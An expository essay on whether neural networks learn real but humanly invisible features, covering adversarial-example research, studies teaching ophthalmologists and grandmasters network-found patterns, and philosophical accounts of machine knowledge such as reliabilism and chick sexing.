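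Changes too faint for people to notice can completely change a network's answer about a picture. In a well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many considered them a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these pictures often exploit features that help the network classify ordinary pictures.

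Features that are each barely informative can identify a category reliably when combined. Suppose grey pictures of cats and dogs have 2,500 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel identifies the animal only 52% of the time. But the sum of the differences from mid-grey over all the pixels averages +25 for cats and −25 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2,500 = 10, so its sign is correct 99.4% of the time.

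If we darken every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02 (about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file), the total falls by 50. The average cat then scores −25, and the network classifies 99.4% of the cats as dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if small changes to the picture can cancel or reverse that correlation. The shape of an ear is a robust feature, because such small changes can't turn a cat's ear into a dog's.

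To test whether real networks use non-robust features, they did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.
2. They gave each training photograph a target category. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every bird and "deer" for every cat.
3. They changed the pixels of each photograph very slightly, until the network put it in the target category.
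4. They replaced the correct label with the target. To a person, the collection now looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

They also repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training photographs | Correct on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on normal ImageNet photographs |
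|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The result from the fixed rule is more informative, because everything visible in the training photographs was misleading. Every picture labelled "cat" showed a bird, so a network that had learned from what people can see would call a normal bird a cat. The new network could answer correctly only by using the faint patterns that the first network associated with each category. Those patterns must also occur in normal photographs, or they would not have helped in the test. This suggests that the first network had learned something real about the photographs that its trainers could not see.

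### Objections to the invisible features

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to check the result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced it independently.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered photographs also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten such features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of normal photographs correctly, so robust features explain part of that result. With the fixed rule, it was right only 6.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so they don't account for the fixed-rule result.

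Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He altered photographs to fool one network while ten others continued to classify them correctly. A new network trained on these photographs with the target labels classified only 2.5% of normal photographs correctly. When he repeated the original experiment with the usual kind of alteration, the new network was right 23.7% or 33.2% of the time, depending on how he limited the changes. Both figures are well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the network that scored 23.7% gave the answer matching the visible features more often (40.4%).

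In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also accepts that some do and some don't, and calls those that don't directly use such features "adversarial bugs".

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that a network can learn to classify normal pictures from another network's mistakes. The original team explained this with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. They took Wallace's finding as support for their account, since the new network learns a useful feature from labels that look wrong. But green grass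 isn't part of a frog, so a feature can pass the relabelling test and still be a shortcut.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the invisible features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. On that account, the network reacts so strongly to faint traces of whiskers that changes too small for us to see can trigger a response, but it has found nothing new about cats.

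In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether these features help with other kinds of training. They made one set of pictures that kept only the robust features of a reduced ImageNet and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set, both with labels and by three methods that don't use them. One of these methods, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the categories from each network's features.

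| Pictures used in training | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy with contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features only | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Non-robust features only | 64.5% | 7.4% |

These figures are percentages of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every training method. This standard is strict, because a pattern could reliably accompany cats without helping a network trained without labels. Still, their result casts doubt on whether non-robust features are as central to the pictures as ears and tails.

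### Artefacts that can still predict

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a feature can be an artefact, whereas much of this debate assumed that every feature is either a real signal or noise. An artefact is a pattern that comes partly from the way an image or signal is processed, and it may still be useful for prediction. Buckner gives the example of lens flare. We can use the bright rings in a photograph to work out where the sun was and how strongly it shone, even though there were no rings in the landscape.

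Buckner's other example comes from cycling in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer that moves across the field of vision. He never had one anywhere else in Germany, so while he lived there the aura was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, but it was not a property of the forest. He suggests that the layers of a network may similarly produce patterns that predict a category without being properties of the things in it.

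More than one network may use such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of other designs could also learn from photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50. If the features are artefacts, they must come from something these networks share or from the way the photographs were made.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks drab to us may look striking to them. The difference in colour is real, although we need instruments to detect it.

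We can't tell which features to trust from predictive success alone, a problem Buckner connects with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds to stay green. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought evolution gave us a sense of which similarities to rely on. A network didn't inherit that sense, so it may rely on patterns that would never occur to us. Some of these might serve science better than our own, and others might fail as soon as conditions change.

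This matters for sciences in which networks predict better than theories do. Buckner discusses AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold much better than earlier methods did. He speculates that it may use patterns that are spread over a whole protein and too complex for any person to grasp. Even if these patterns are artefacts, they could be useful to someone who only needs to know the fold, though less so to a chemist who wants to change it.

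Buckner proposes three ways to identify artefacts. Researchers can classify the features and trace what produces each kind, as engineers did when they found that a setting in image-generating networks caused checkerboard patterns. They can check whether different methods find the same feature. They can also intervene on a feature and see whether this lets them change anything in the world. A migraine pill would remove the aura a person sees in a forest without changing the forest, so the aura is an artefact. If adjusting one of AlphaFold's patterns let chemists produce a protein with a chosen fold, that pattern would be more than an artefact. Buckner thinks this last test may be too strict for some sciences, which could accept a pattern that holds up across many situations.

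### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Buckner's second test raises the question of how far networks agree. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' internal features grow more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are all approaching the same model of the world. They measured similarity by checking whether two networks treat the same items as close neighbours. For example, if three of the ten photographs closest to a given one are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.3. The overlap between picture and text networks grew as the networks improved but remained far from complete.

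Adversarial examples also show that networks share features. In Nakkiran's tests, the usual alterations designed to fool one network caused a newly trained network to give the same wrong answer 52.1% or 82.5% of the time, depending on the limit on the changes. His specially constructed alterations did so less than 2% of the time. Of the five network designs that Ilyas and colleagues compared, those that learned most from the altered photographs were also the easiest to fool with alterations made for another network. This would make sense if these networks used similar non-robust features.

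But those networks had also learned from the same photographs and labels. If nearly all the wolves in a collection are on snow, a hundred separately trained networks may all learn to use snow, and we would learn nothing about wolves from their agreement. Changing the training method is a better test, and it removed most of the agreement. Li and colleagues found that alterations made to fool a network trained by one method hardly ever fooled networks trained by another.

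Results from 2026 are also evidence that networks do not fully converge on the same features. In the audit of ImageNet, removing the background hurt EVA-02's performance far more than Gemma 4's, so EVA-02 evidently relied on it more. Networks trained with language guidance still differ from standard ones in how much they use shape.

Networks don't necessarily learn the features people use. Bülthoff, Manno and Zhao (2023), in *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently*, trained three networks to sort faces by sex, then altered the faces, either making them look like the opposite sex or exaggerating what was distinctive about each person. The changes affected the networks' answers differently from people's.

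Agreement between networks is better evidence that a feature is real when the networks have less in common. Networks that predict sex from retinal photographs could all share the same shortcut if they learned from one clinic's patients and camera. If networks trained by different methods, on photographs from different countries and cameras, all relied on the same unexplained feature near the optic disc, that feature would be much more likely to be a real property of the eye.

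## Can people learn what the network has found?

If a network relies on an unexplained feature near the optic disc, an ophthalmologist can't use that feature until somebody works out what to look for. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to use a network to find out how men's and women's healthy retinas differ, and then to teach doctors the differences (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*).

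A common way to examine a network's answer is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the answer most. It shows where the network found something but not what, and people read such maps badly. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with captioned pictures, such as a cab with the word "cab" under it. One network classified the pictures by the caption and another by the object. Of 50 people who saw saliency maps, only 52% could tell which cue a network used, and guessing would have been right half the time.

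Delavari and colleagues therefore treated such pictures only as a source of ideas, which they would then have to test on other eyes.

### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

They took a VGG network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on part of a set of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, from a public collection and a hospital in Vancouver. On the photographs they set aside, its AUC was 0.658 for the public collection and 0.728 for the hospital. A copy trained on shuffled labels scored 0.480 and 0.422, no better than guessing.

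The saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The researchers then changed the pixels of real photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The disc faded in the "female" versions.

These impressions suggested that the vessels and disc are more prominent in men. That was too vague to test, so the researchers turned it into 14 measurements. Four described the disc and the ring of retina around it, and six described the area that vessels cover in different parts of the retina. Three were the number of vessel branches, the number of junctions, and the total length of the vessels. The last was the size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea, which the researchers expected to be larger in women.

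They took the measurements from 100 new photographs and reported that nine of the 14 differed between men and women as predicted. If none of the differences had been real, about 0.7 of the 14 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The paper is inconsistent about which measurements passed. Its results show ten below the threshold, not nine. The text also includes vessel coverage near the fovea among the nine, but the retest has coverage of the whole retina instead.

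For the retest, the researchers used 400 more photographs and a stricter threshold that allowed for the number of tests. Five differences held:

| Difference | Men's average | Women's average | Gap in the first test | Gap in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's vessels have more nodes, such as junctions | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Men's vessels have more branches | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
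| Men's vessels have a greater total length | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| The ring around the disc is darker in men (brightness from 0 to 1) | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter on the temple side in men | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The gaps are in standard deviations, and all of them shrank in the retest. A test on 100 photographs can detect only large differences, so the differences that pass tend to be ones exaggerated by chance. The size of the optic disc had one of the larger gaps at first (0.71), but its gap was only 0.12 in the retest, and it failed. Two of the five measurements that passed the retest, total length and coverage of the upper quarter, did so only narrowly.

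The remaining differences are too small to identify anyone's sex on their own. If we pick a man and a woman at random, the man's retina has more nodes about 58% of the time.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's, without feedback. They then spent about 15 minutes on a short illustrated presentation about the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterward, everyone judged 100 pairs again, without feedback.

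| Stage | Ophthalmologists | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Practice with feedback | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After training | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Neither the ophthalmologists nor the novices did better than chance before training, and both groups improved by about 14 percentage points. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage at any stage, and the novices did slightly better on the practice pairs.

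Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older finding about telling male day-old chicks from female ones, a skill reputed to take years to learn. Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, who quickly did as well as the professionals. The hard part may be finding the feature, after which almost anyone can apply it.

The experiment doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because no group practised with feedback but without the presentation. If the five measurements were independent, someone who combined them perfectly would pick the man's eye in about 65% of pairs. The real limit is probably lower, because the measurements are related. For example, a retina with more branches also has more junctions. The doctors' 65.9% is therefore surprisingly good for people judging by eye. They may have picked up other cues during practice,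 or they may see fine vessels better than the measuring software does. The study reports no later test of whether they remembered what they had learned.

The AUC is a score on the same kind of pairs, so the doctors' 65.9% corresponds to an AUC of 0.659. The network had 0.658 on one set of photographs and 0.728 on the other. Delavari and colleagues call these results "on par" and take them as consistent with the idea that people had adopted all the knowledge they had extracted from the network. But their network was weak. It had trained on only about 3,300 photographs, and the network of Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97. Measured from the 0.5 of guessing, the doctors achieved

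(0.659 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5) = 0.34,

or about a third of the best network's advantage. This is only a rough comparison, because the photographs were different.

### Did the network use the same differences?

The retest showed that the five differences exist in these patients' eyes, and the training session suggests that people can learn to use them. Neither result shows that the network used them, because the researchers tested their hypotheses on eyes, not on the network. To test the network, they could, for example, have darkened the ring around the disc in women's photographs and checked whether the network's score for "male" rose.

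The researchers may have misread the network. The altered pictures showed thick vessels all over the retina, but in the retest, vessels covered the same share of the whole retina in men and women (14.5%). The differences that held up were mostly in the number and length of the branches. The network may have been responding to the vessels' thickness or contrast, which the researchers didn't measure directly, and the number of branches may just be correlated with these.

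Specialists can also find such differences without looking inside a network. Delavari and colleagues cite Yamashita and colleagues, who knew that networks could predict sex from the retina and tested about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. Yamashita's team also found differences in the vessels, the optic disc and the area around it, and the combined measurements predicted sex correctly for 77.9% of people. Delavari and colleagues object that the team made all these comparisons on one set of photographs without allowing for differences that arise by chance. Still, the most useful thing eye specialists learned from the early networks may have been that there were differences to find.

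The method also depends on what the researchers happen to notice. Other studies had suggested that the sexes differ in the macula, the central area of the retina, but the team didn't notice it as a separate theme in the altered pictures, so they didn't pursue it. Doctors also have no medical need to read a patient's sex from a photograph. Delavari and colleagues chose the task because nearly every medical record includes the patient's sex. They hope the same procedure will find signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's, but they haven't yet shown that it can.

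### What a chess program knows and people don't

Ophthalmologists had not known that a person's sex could be identified from the retina, but nobody had tried to become good at it. Chess is a harder test because strong players have studied it for centuries, and a program would have to find something they had all missed.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) divides chess knowledge into what only machines know, what only people know, and what both know. Schut and colleagues argue that most attempts to interpret networks, such as network dissection, look only at the shared part because they search for concepts that people already have.

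People and chess networks share many concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal features, although the program had never seen a human game. The overlap may not be complete, however. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may hold knowledge that people lack, or the same ideas in a form that is harder to read.

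Schut and colleagues looked for signs of extra knowledge by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They counted how many independent directions the network's outputs varied in. In one late layer, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', even though the board positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from the grandmasters'. This is indirect evidence at best, since it shows that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that human games lack but not that the patterns are useful.

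### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues searched for particular concepts by comparing the continuations AlphaZero chose with ones it rejected. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it chooses a move. If a concept explains its choice, the chosen continuation should score higher than a rejected one along some direction in the network's outputs.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and we compare the preferred and rejected lines after one move and after two. After the first move, the outputs are (0.6, 0.4, 0.9) in the preferred line and (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) in the rejected one. After the second, they are (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Only the first neuron is higher in the preferred line both times, so the simplest direction that fits uses that neuron alone. The actual method likewise looks for the direction that satisfies all the comparisons with the smallest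 total weight. It can also find reasons for avoiding something, by requiring the preferred line to score lower.

A real layer has thousands of neurons, so some direction will nearly always fit, whether or not it means anything. The researchers reduced the risk of a spurious match by comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves. They also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, hoping to find ideas it had learned only near the end of training.

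They then kept only the concepts that another network could learn. For each one, they collected positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something from the examples beyond how to play better chess in general. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

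The final filter tested each concept for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild the concept's direction from the main directions in which AlphaZero's games vary, and then from those of human games. Suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction of the human games is (1, 0) and that of AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The closest match using the human direction is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. The closest match using AlphaZero's is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36, so the concept counts as closer to AlphaZero's games. A concept had to be closer to AlphaZero's games for every number of main directions the researchers tried, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed.

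A concept that passes isn't necessarily unknown to people. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it, or decide against it because it is too risky for a person to carry out.

In one example from the opening, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White lost nothing by the detour, and the pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

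Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and so is sacrificing a queen, but they consider the combination new. They also admit that it isn't obvious what this position has in common with the others that belong to the same concept.

### Four grandmasters

Since the concepts had no names, the researchers taught them by example. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each three or four concepts. The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the puzzles were meant to illustrate.

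| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the last score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. The published version lists 15 puzzles for that score but still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits only the old score. It also adds warnings about the study's size.

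All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, but the evidence is thin. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the training had no effect and each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues also consider the size of the changes, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, and call the improvement statistically significant. They report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if they calculated it across the 13 concepts. With the larger error, the improvement would probably still be significant, but by a much smaller margin.

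Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, a grandmaster may expect the answer to be a quiet, unnatural-looking move and search for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players of this strength look for such moves anyway. The student network had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but the grandmasters had no equivalent. Having another four players study solutions unrelated to the concepts in the final test would have separated the two explanations. The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each phase had only four per concept.

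An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its choice is usually good, but a grandmaster who found a different, equally good move would have scored nothing. He could also have raised his score by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. This is the human simulator problem in reverse, with a person learning to predict a network's answers. Scoring the answers with an unrelated chess program would help show whether the grandmasters had improved at chess or only at imitating AlphaZero.

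The players' comments suggest that at least some of them understood the ideas. One called a move "useful" and explained that it stopped an enemy knight and prepared a later pawn advance, which he described as "not natural". He had already seen AlphaZero's line, but he could give reasons for it in ordinary chess terms.

AlphaZero learned without human labels. As with Samuel's draughts program, the rules of the game determined who had won. The study can therefore provide evidence of knowledge that people didn't have, but it can't show a network knowing more than the person who labelled its examples.

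### Learning from right and wrong alone

The grandmasters saw whole continuations and the ophthalmologists had the differences explained to them, but a network gets neither. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tested what people can learn from examples and correct answers without explanation, which is closer to how a network learns.

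They started from a skill that doctors have but can't explain. After seeing a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for half a second, radiologists can tell better than chance whether it is abnormal. This holds even when the mammogram shows the patient's healthy breast or was taken years before a tumour became visible. Polanyi's medical students learned the same way, by practising on cases at the bedside.

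In each of nine sessions, fifteen people without medical training viewed 720 mammograms for 0.5 to 2.5 seconds each and rated how abnormal each one seemed. After every rating, the computer showed whether they were right and whether the breast was normal. They took a test of 200 other mammograms before the training, right after it, and seven to ten days later. Some of the abnormal mammograms showed visible tumours and others did not.

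The training had little effect on the group as a whole. Its AUC rose from 0.582 to 0.589, then fell to 0.568. Raat and colleagues' preferred measure of accuracy, on which 0 means guessing, rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then fell to 0.26, and even the rise could easily have been due to chance. The clearest change was that people became more likely to call a mammogram abnormal, whether or not it was.

Raat and colleagues then looked separately at the nine people whose scores tended to rise during the sessions. These "learners" improved significantly on the test, including on pictures without a visible tumour, but had lost most of the gain by the last test. The finding is suggestive, but the researchers selected this group by its progress in training, and the other six people had the same lessons. The finding fits earlier evidence that a radiologist's skill at this task correlates with the number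 of cases seen per year and not with years of experience, which suggests that the skill may need constant practice.

After nearly 6,500 examples, people had learned less about reading mammograms than the ophthalmologists learned about identifying sex in 15 minutes. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the difference is consistent with the chick results. When a feature can be described, people may learn as much from the description as from thousands of labelled examples.

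The mammogram study also included a network built to detect breast cancer. It found cancers with visible tumours but struggled with the other abnormal pictures, which trained radiologists can judge better than chance. This may be an example of what Schut and colleagues describe as knowledge that people have and a machine lacks, at least for that network.

### What could people never learn?

Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they thought new concepts might be just within such players' reach. They borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A beginner would learn little from seeing AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. So whether people can acquire a piece of knowledge depends on who they are and on what counts as acquiring it.

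If the grandmasters really did learn from examples, people can sometimes learn a concept they have no words for. Faintness is a more serious barrier than a lack of words. In the invented pictures where every pixel was 0.01 brighter for cats, nobody could see the difference, however long they practised, but anyone could learn the rule and apply it with a light meter and a calculator. The radiologists who couldn't even recognise a filtered X-ray were in a similar position, except that nobody could tell them what rule the network had found.

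Some rules are hard to discover because their parts are useless separately. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each of several features is present or absent with equal probability, and the answer is "yes" if the number present is odd. Someone who knows every feature but one can only guess, because the missing feature reverses the answer half the time. A learner told only whether each answer was right or wrong would therefore see no improvement from noticing one feature, or even nineteen out of twenty. Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence, and a child could apply it by counting.

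The example also shows that studies that test features separately, like the one on retinas, can miss a difference. If sex affected some combination of vessels and disc without changing the average of either, none of the 14 comparisons would have detected it.

The strongest candidate for knowledge that people can't acquire is a rule that can be stated only by listing the network's weights. A person could in principle do the network's calculations by hand, but an image network may have tens of millions of weights. At one multiplication per second, using 30 million of them once each would take almost a year for a single photograph. The person would then have the network's answer for that photograph but would be no better at judging the next one.

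It is hard to prove that a network's rule is of this kind, because there may be a shorter description that nobody has found. In Dieck and colleagues' quiz, ophthalmologists who had learned about the angles between vessels did barely better than guessing. Delavari and colleagues then taught others to look for different features, and they did somewhat better, so the quiz had not shown that the task was beyond human sight. The doctors still fall far short of the best networks, and nobody knows whether the rest of the gap comes from differences too complicated for people to learn or from simple ones that no one has described yet.

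## Does a network that classifies well know anything?

The best networks tell men's retinas from women's far more accurately than ophthalmologists do, but that may not mean the networks know something the doctors don't. A thermometer is more accurate than a doctor's hand on a forehead, and few people would say that a thermometer knows anything. Philosophers have long asked what knowledge requires besides correct answers, and we can apply most of their proposals to a network.

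### Truth, belief and justification

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. A trainer who looks at a clear photograph of a tabby and labels it "cat" meets all three conditions.

A network that outputs 0.97 for "cat" on the same photograph meets the condition of truth, because the output is above the cut-off and the animal is a cat. It is harder to say whether the network believes the animal is a cat, because a score of 0.97 looks like a strong belief but may be only a number that a program prints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemology* lists Radford, McGinn and Lewis among the philosophers who don't think knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford's example was a man who once learned the dates of English kings but has forgotten that he did, so he thinks he is guessing when he gets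 many of them right.

If justification means being able to state good reasons, the network has none, because it can't give a reason for its answer. The trainer may lack justification too, since much of her knowledge is tacit and she may be able to say only "it looks like a cat".

If knowledge didn't require justification, lucky guesses would count as knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes the American philosopher Keith Lehrer, who held that someone who accepts a claim without evidence and happens to be right does not know it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that even a justified true belief can be true by luck. In Lehrer's version, a man called Nogot gives a colleague misleading evidence that he owns a Ford. She concludes that somebody in the office owns one, which is true only because a Mr Havit does.

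The network that told wolves from huskies by the snow can also be right by luck. It correctly labels a real wolf at a ski resort "wolf", but it would have given the same answer for a husky there. Robert Nozick proposed a condition for knowledge that excludes this case, requiring that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false.

### Dependable processes

Such cases led many philosophers to look at how a belief comes about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Frank Ramsey held, in work published posthumously in 1931, that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. In 1979, Alvin Goldman developed a related theory, arguing that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, such as seeing or remembering. Wishful thinking doesn't justify a belief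 because it so often produces false ones. Goldman did not say exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, but it has to be well above half and can be less than 100%.

On this theory, called reliabilism, the believer doesn't need to know how the process works or be able to defend it. Some reliabilists also drop justification as a condition of knowledge. Olsson points out that this avoids an endless regress, in which every belief needs another justified belief to support it.

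A classifier that is right 95% of the time seems to meet the reliabilist's main condition, but reliability is hard to measure, partly because a network outputs scores rather than plain answers. We could require the scores to match the frequencies, so that 80% of photographs that score 0.8 for "cat" show cats. Goldman objected that a person can achieve this without any insight. Someone who is right about 70% of the time overall could give all her opinions a confidence of 0.7.

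Suppose 30% of a collection shows cats. One network outputs 0.3 for every photograph. Another outputs 0.9 for a third of them, of which 90% show cats, and 0 for the rest, which contain none. The scores of both networks match the frequencies perfectly. Their average squared errors are

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

and

⅓ × [0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)²] = 0.03,

so only the second network can tell the photographs apart.

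Another difficulty is deciding which answers to count. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman described a man who sees a maple tree from his window on a sunny afternoon. His belief that it is a maple can be described as coming from perception, from sight, or from looking at a maple in good light, and these may differ in reliability. Similarly, the network that uses snow is right about 95% of photographs like those in the training collection but only 50% of animals at the ski resort, and its answer for a wolf on snow could be counted in either group. Jack Lyons suggests specifying the exact algorithm and whatever conditions affect its working, such as the light. We have a network's algorithm in full, but we can't work out from it which photographs to test the network on.

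### What chicken sexers can say

Chick sexing is a favourite example among reliabilists. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) explains that it interests philosophers because it appears to be knowledge without rational justification. Hatcheries want to keep female chicks and discard males soon after they hatch, when the two look almost the same. Expert sexers sort about a thousand chicks an hour, supposedly without knowing how they do it. Horsey quotes one sexer's remark about a difficult chick: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

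The professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) gave a less mysterious account. They said they looked for the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Some described the male's as round and the female's as pointy. Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, could circle the place to look on a photograph. When the researchers drew the difference as a convex bump versus a flat or concave one, he agreed. But the sexers also said they matched chicks to "types", and one counted 45 types for each sex. None remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. Horsey describes training in which teachers point out the cues, so practice may have differed between schools.

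Biederman and Shiffrar described the difference in shape on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. They tested novices and five professionals on 18 photographs originally chosen to show rare and difficult chicks.

| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
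| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The professionals estimated their best accuracy at work as 99.4%. They probably did worse on the photographs because a sexer with a live chick can squeeze the bead to see its shape change. After reading the instructions, but not before, the novices misclassified many of the same photographs as the professionals. This suggests that the professionals were relying largely on the shape of the bead, whether or not they would have described it that way.

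Real sexers also have excellent evidence that they are reliable. They learned on live birds that experts then checked, and when they disagreed about a chick, they cut it open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer earned nothing unless she was right more than 35/36, or 97.2%, of the time. Even a sexer who could not describe the bead could cite her pay slips as evidence that she was nearly always right. To show that reliability alone is enough for knowledge, philosophers need an example of a sexer without such evidence.

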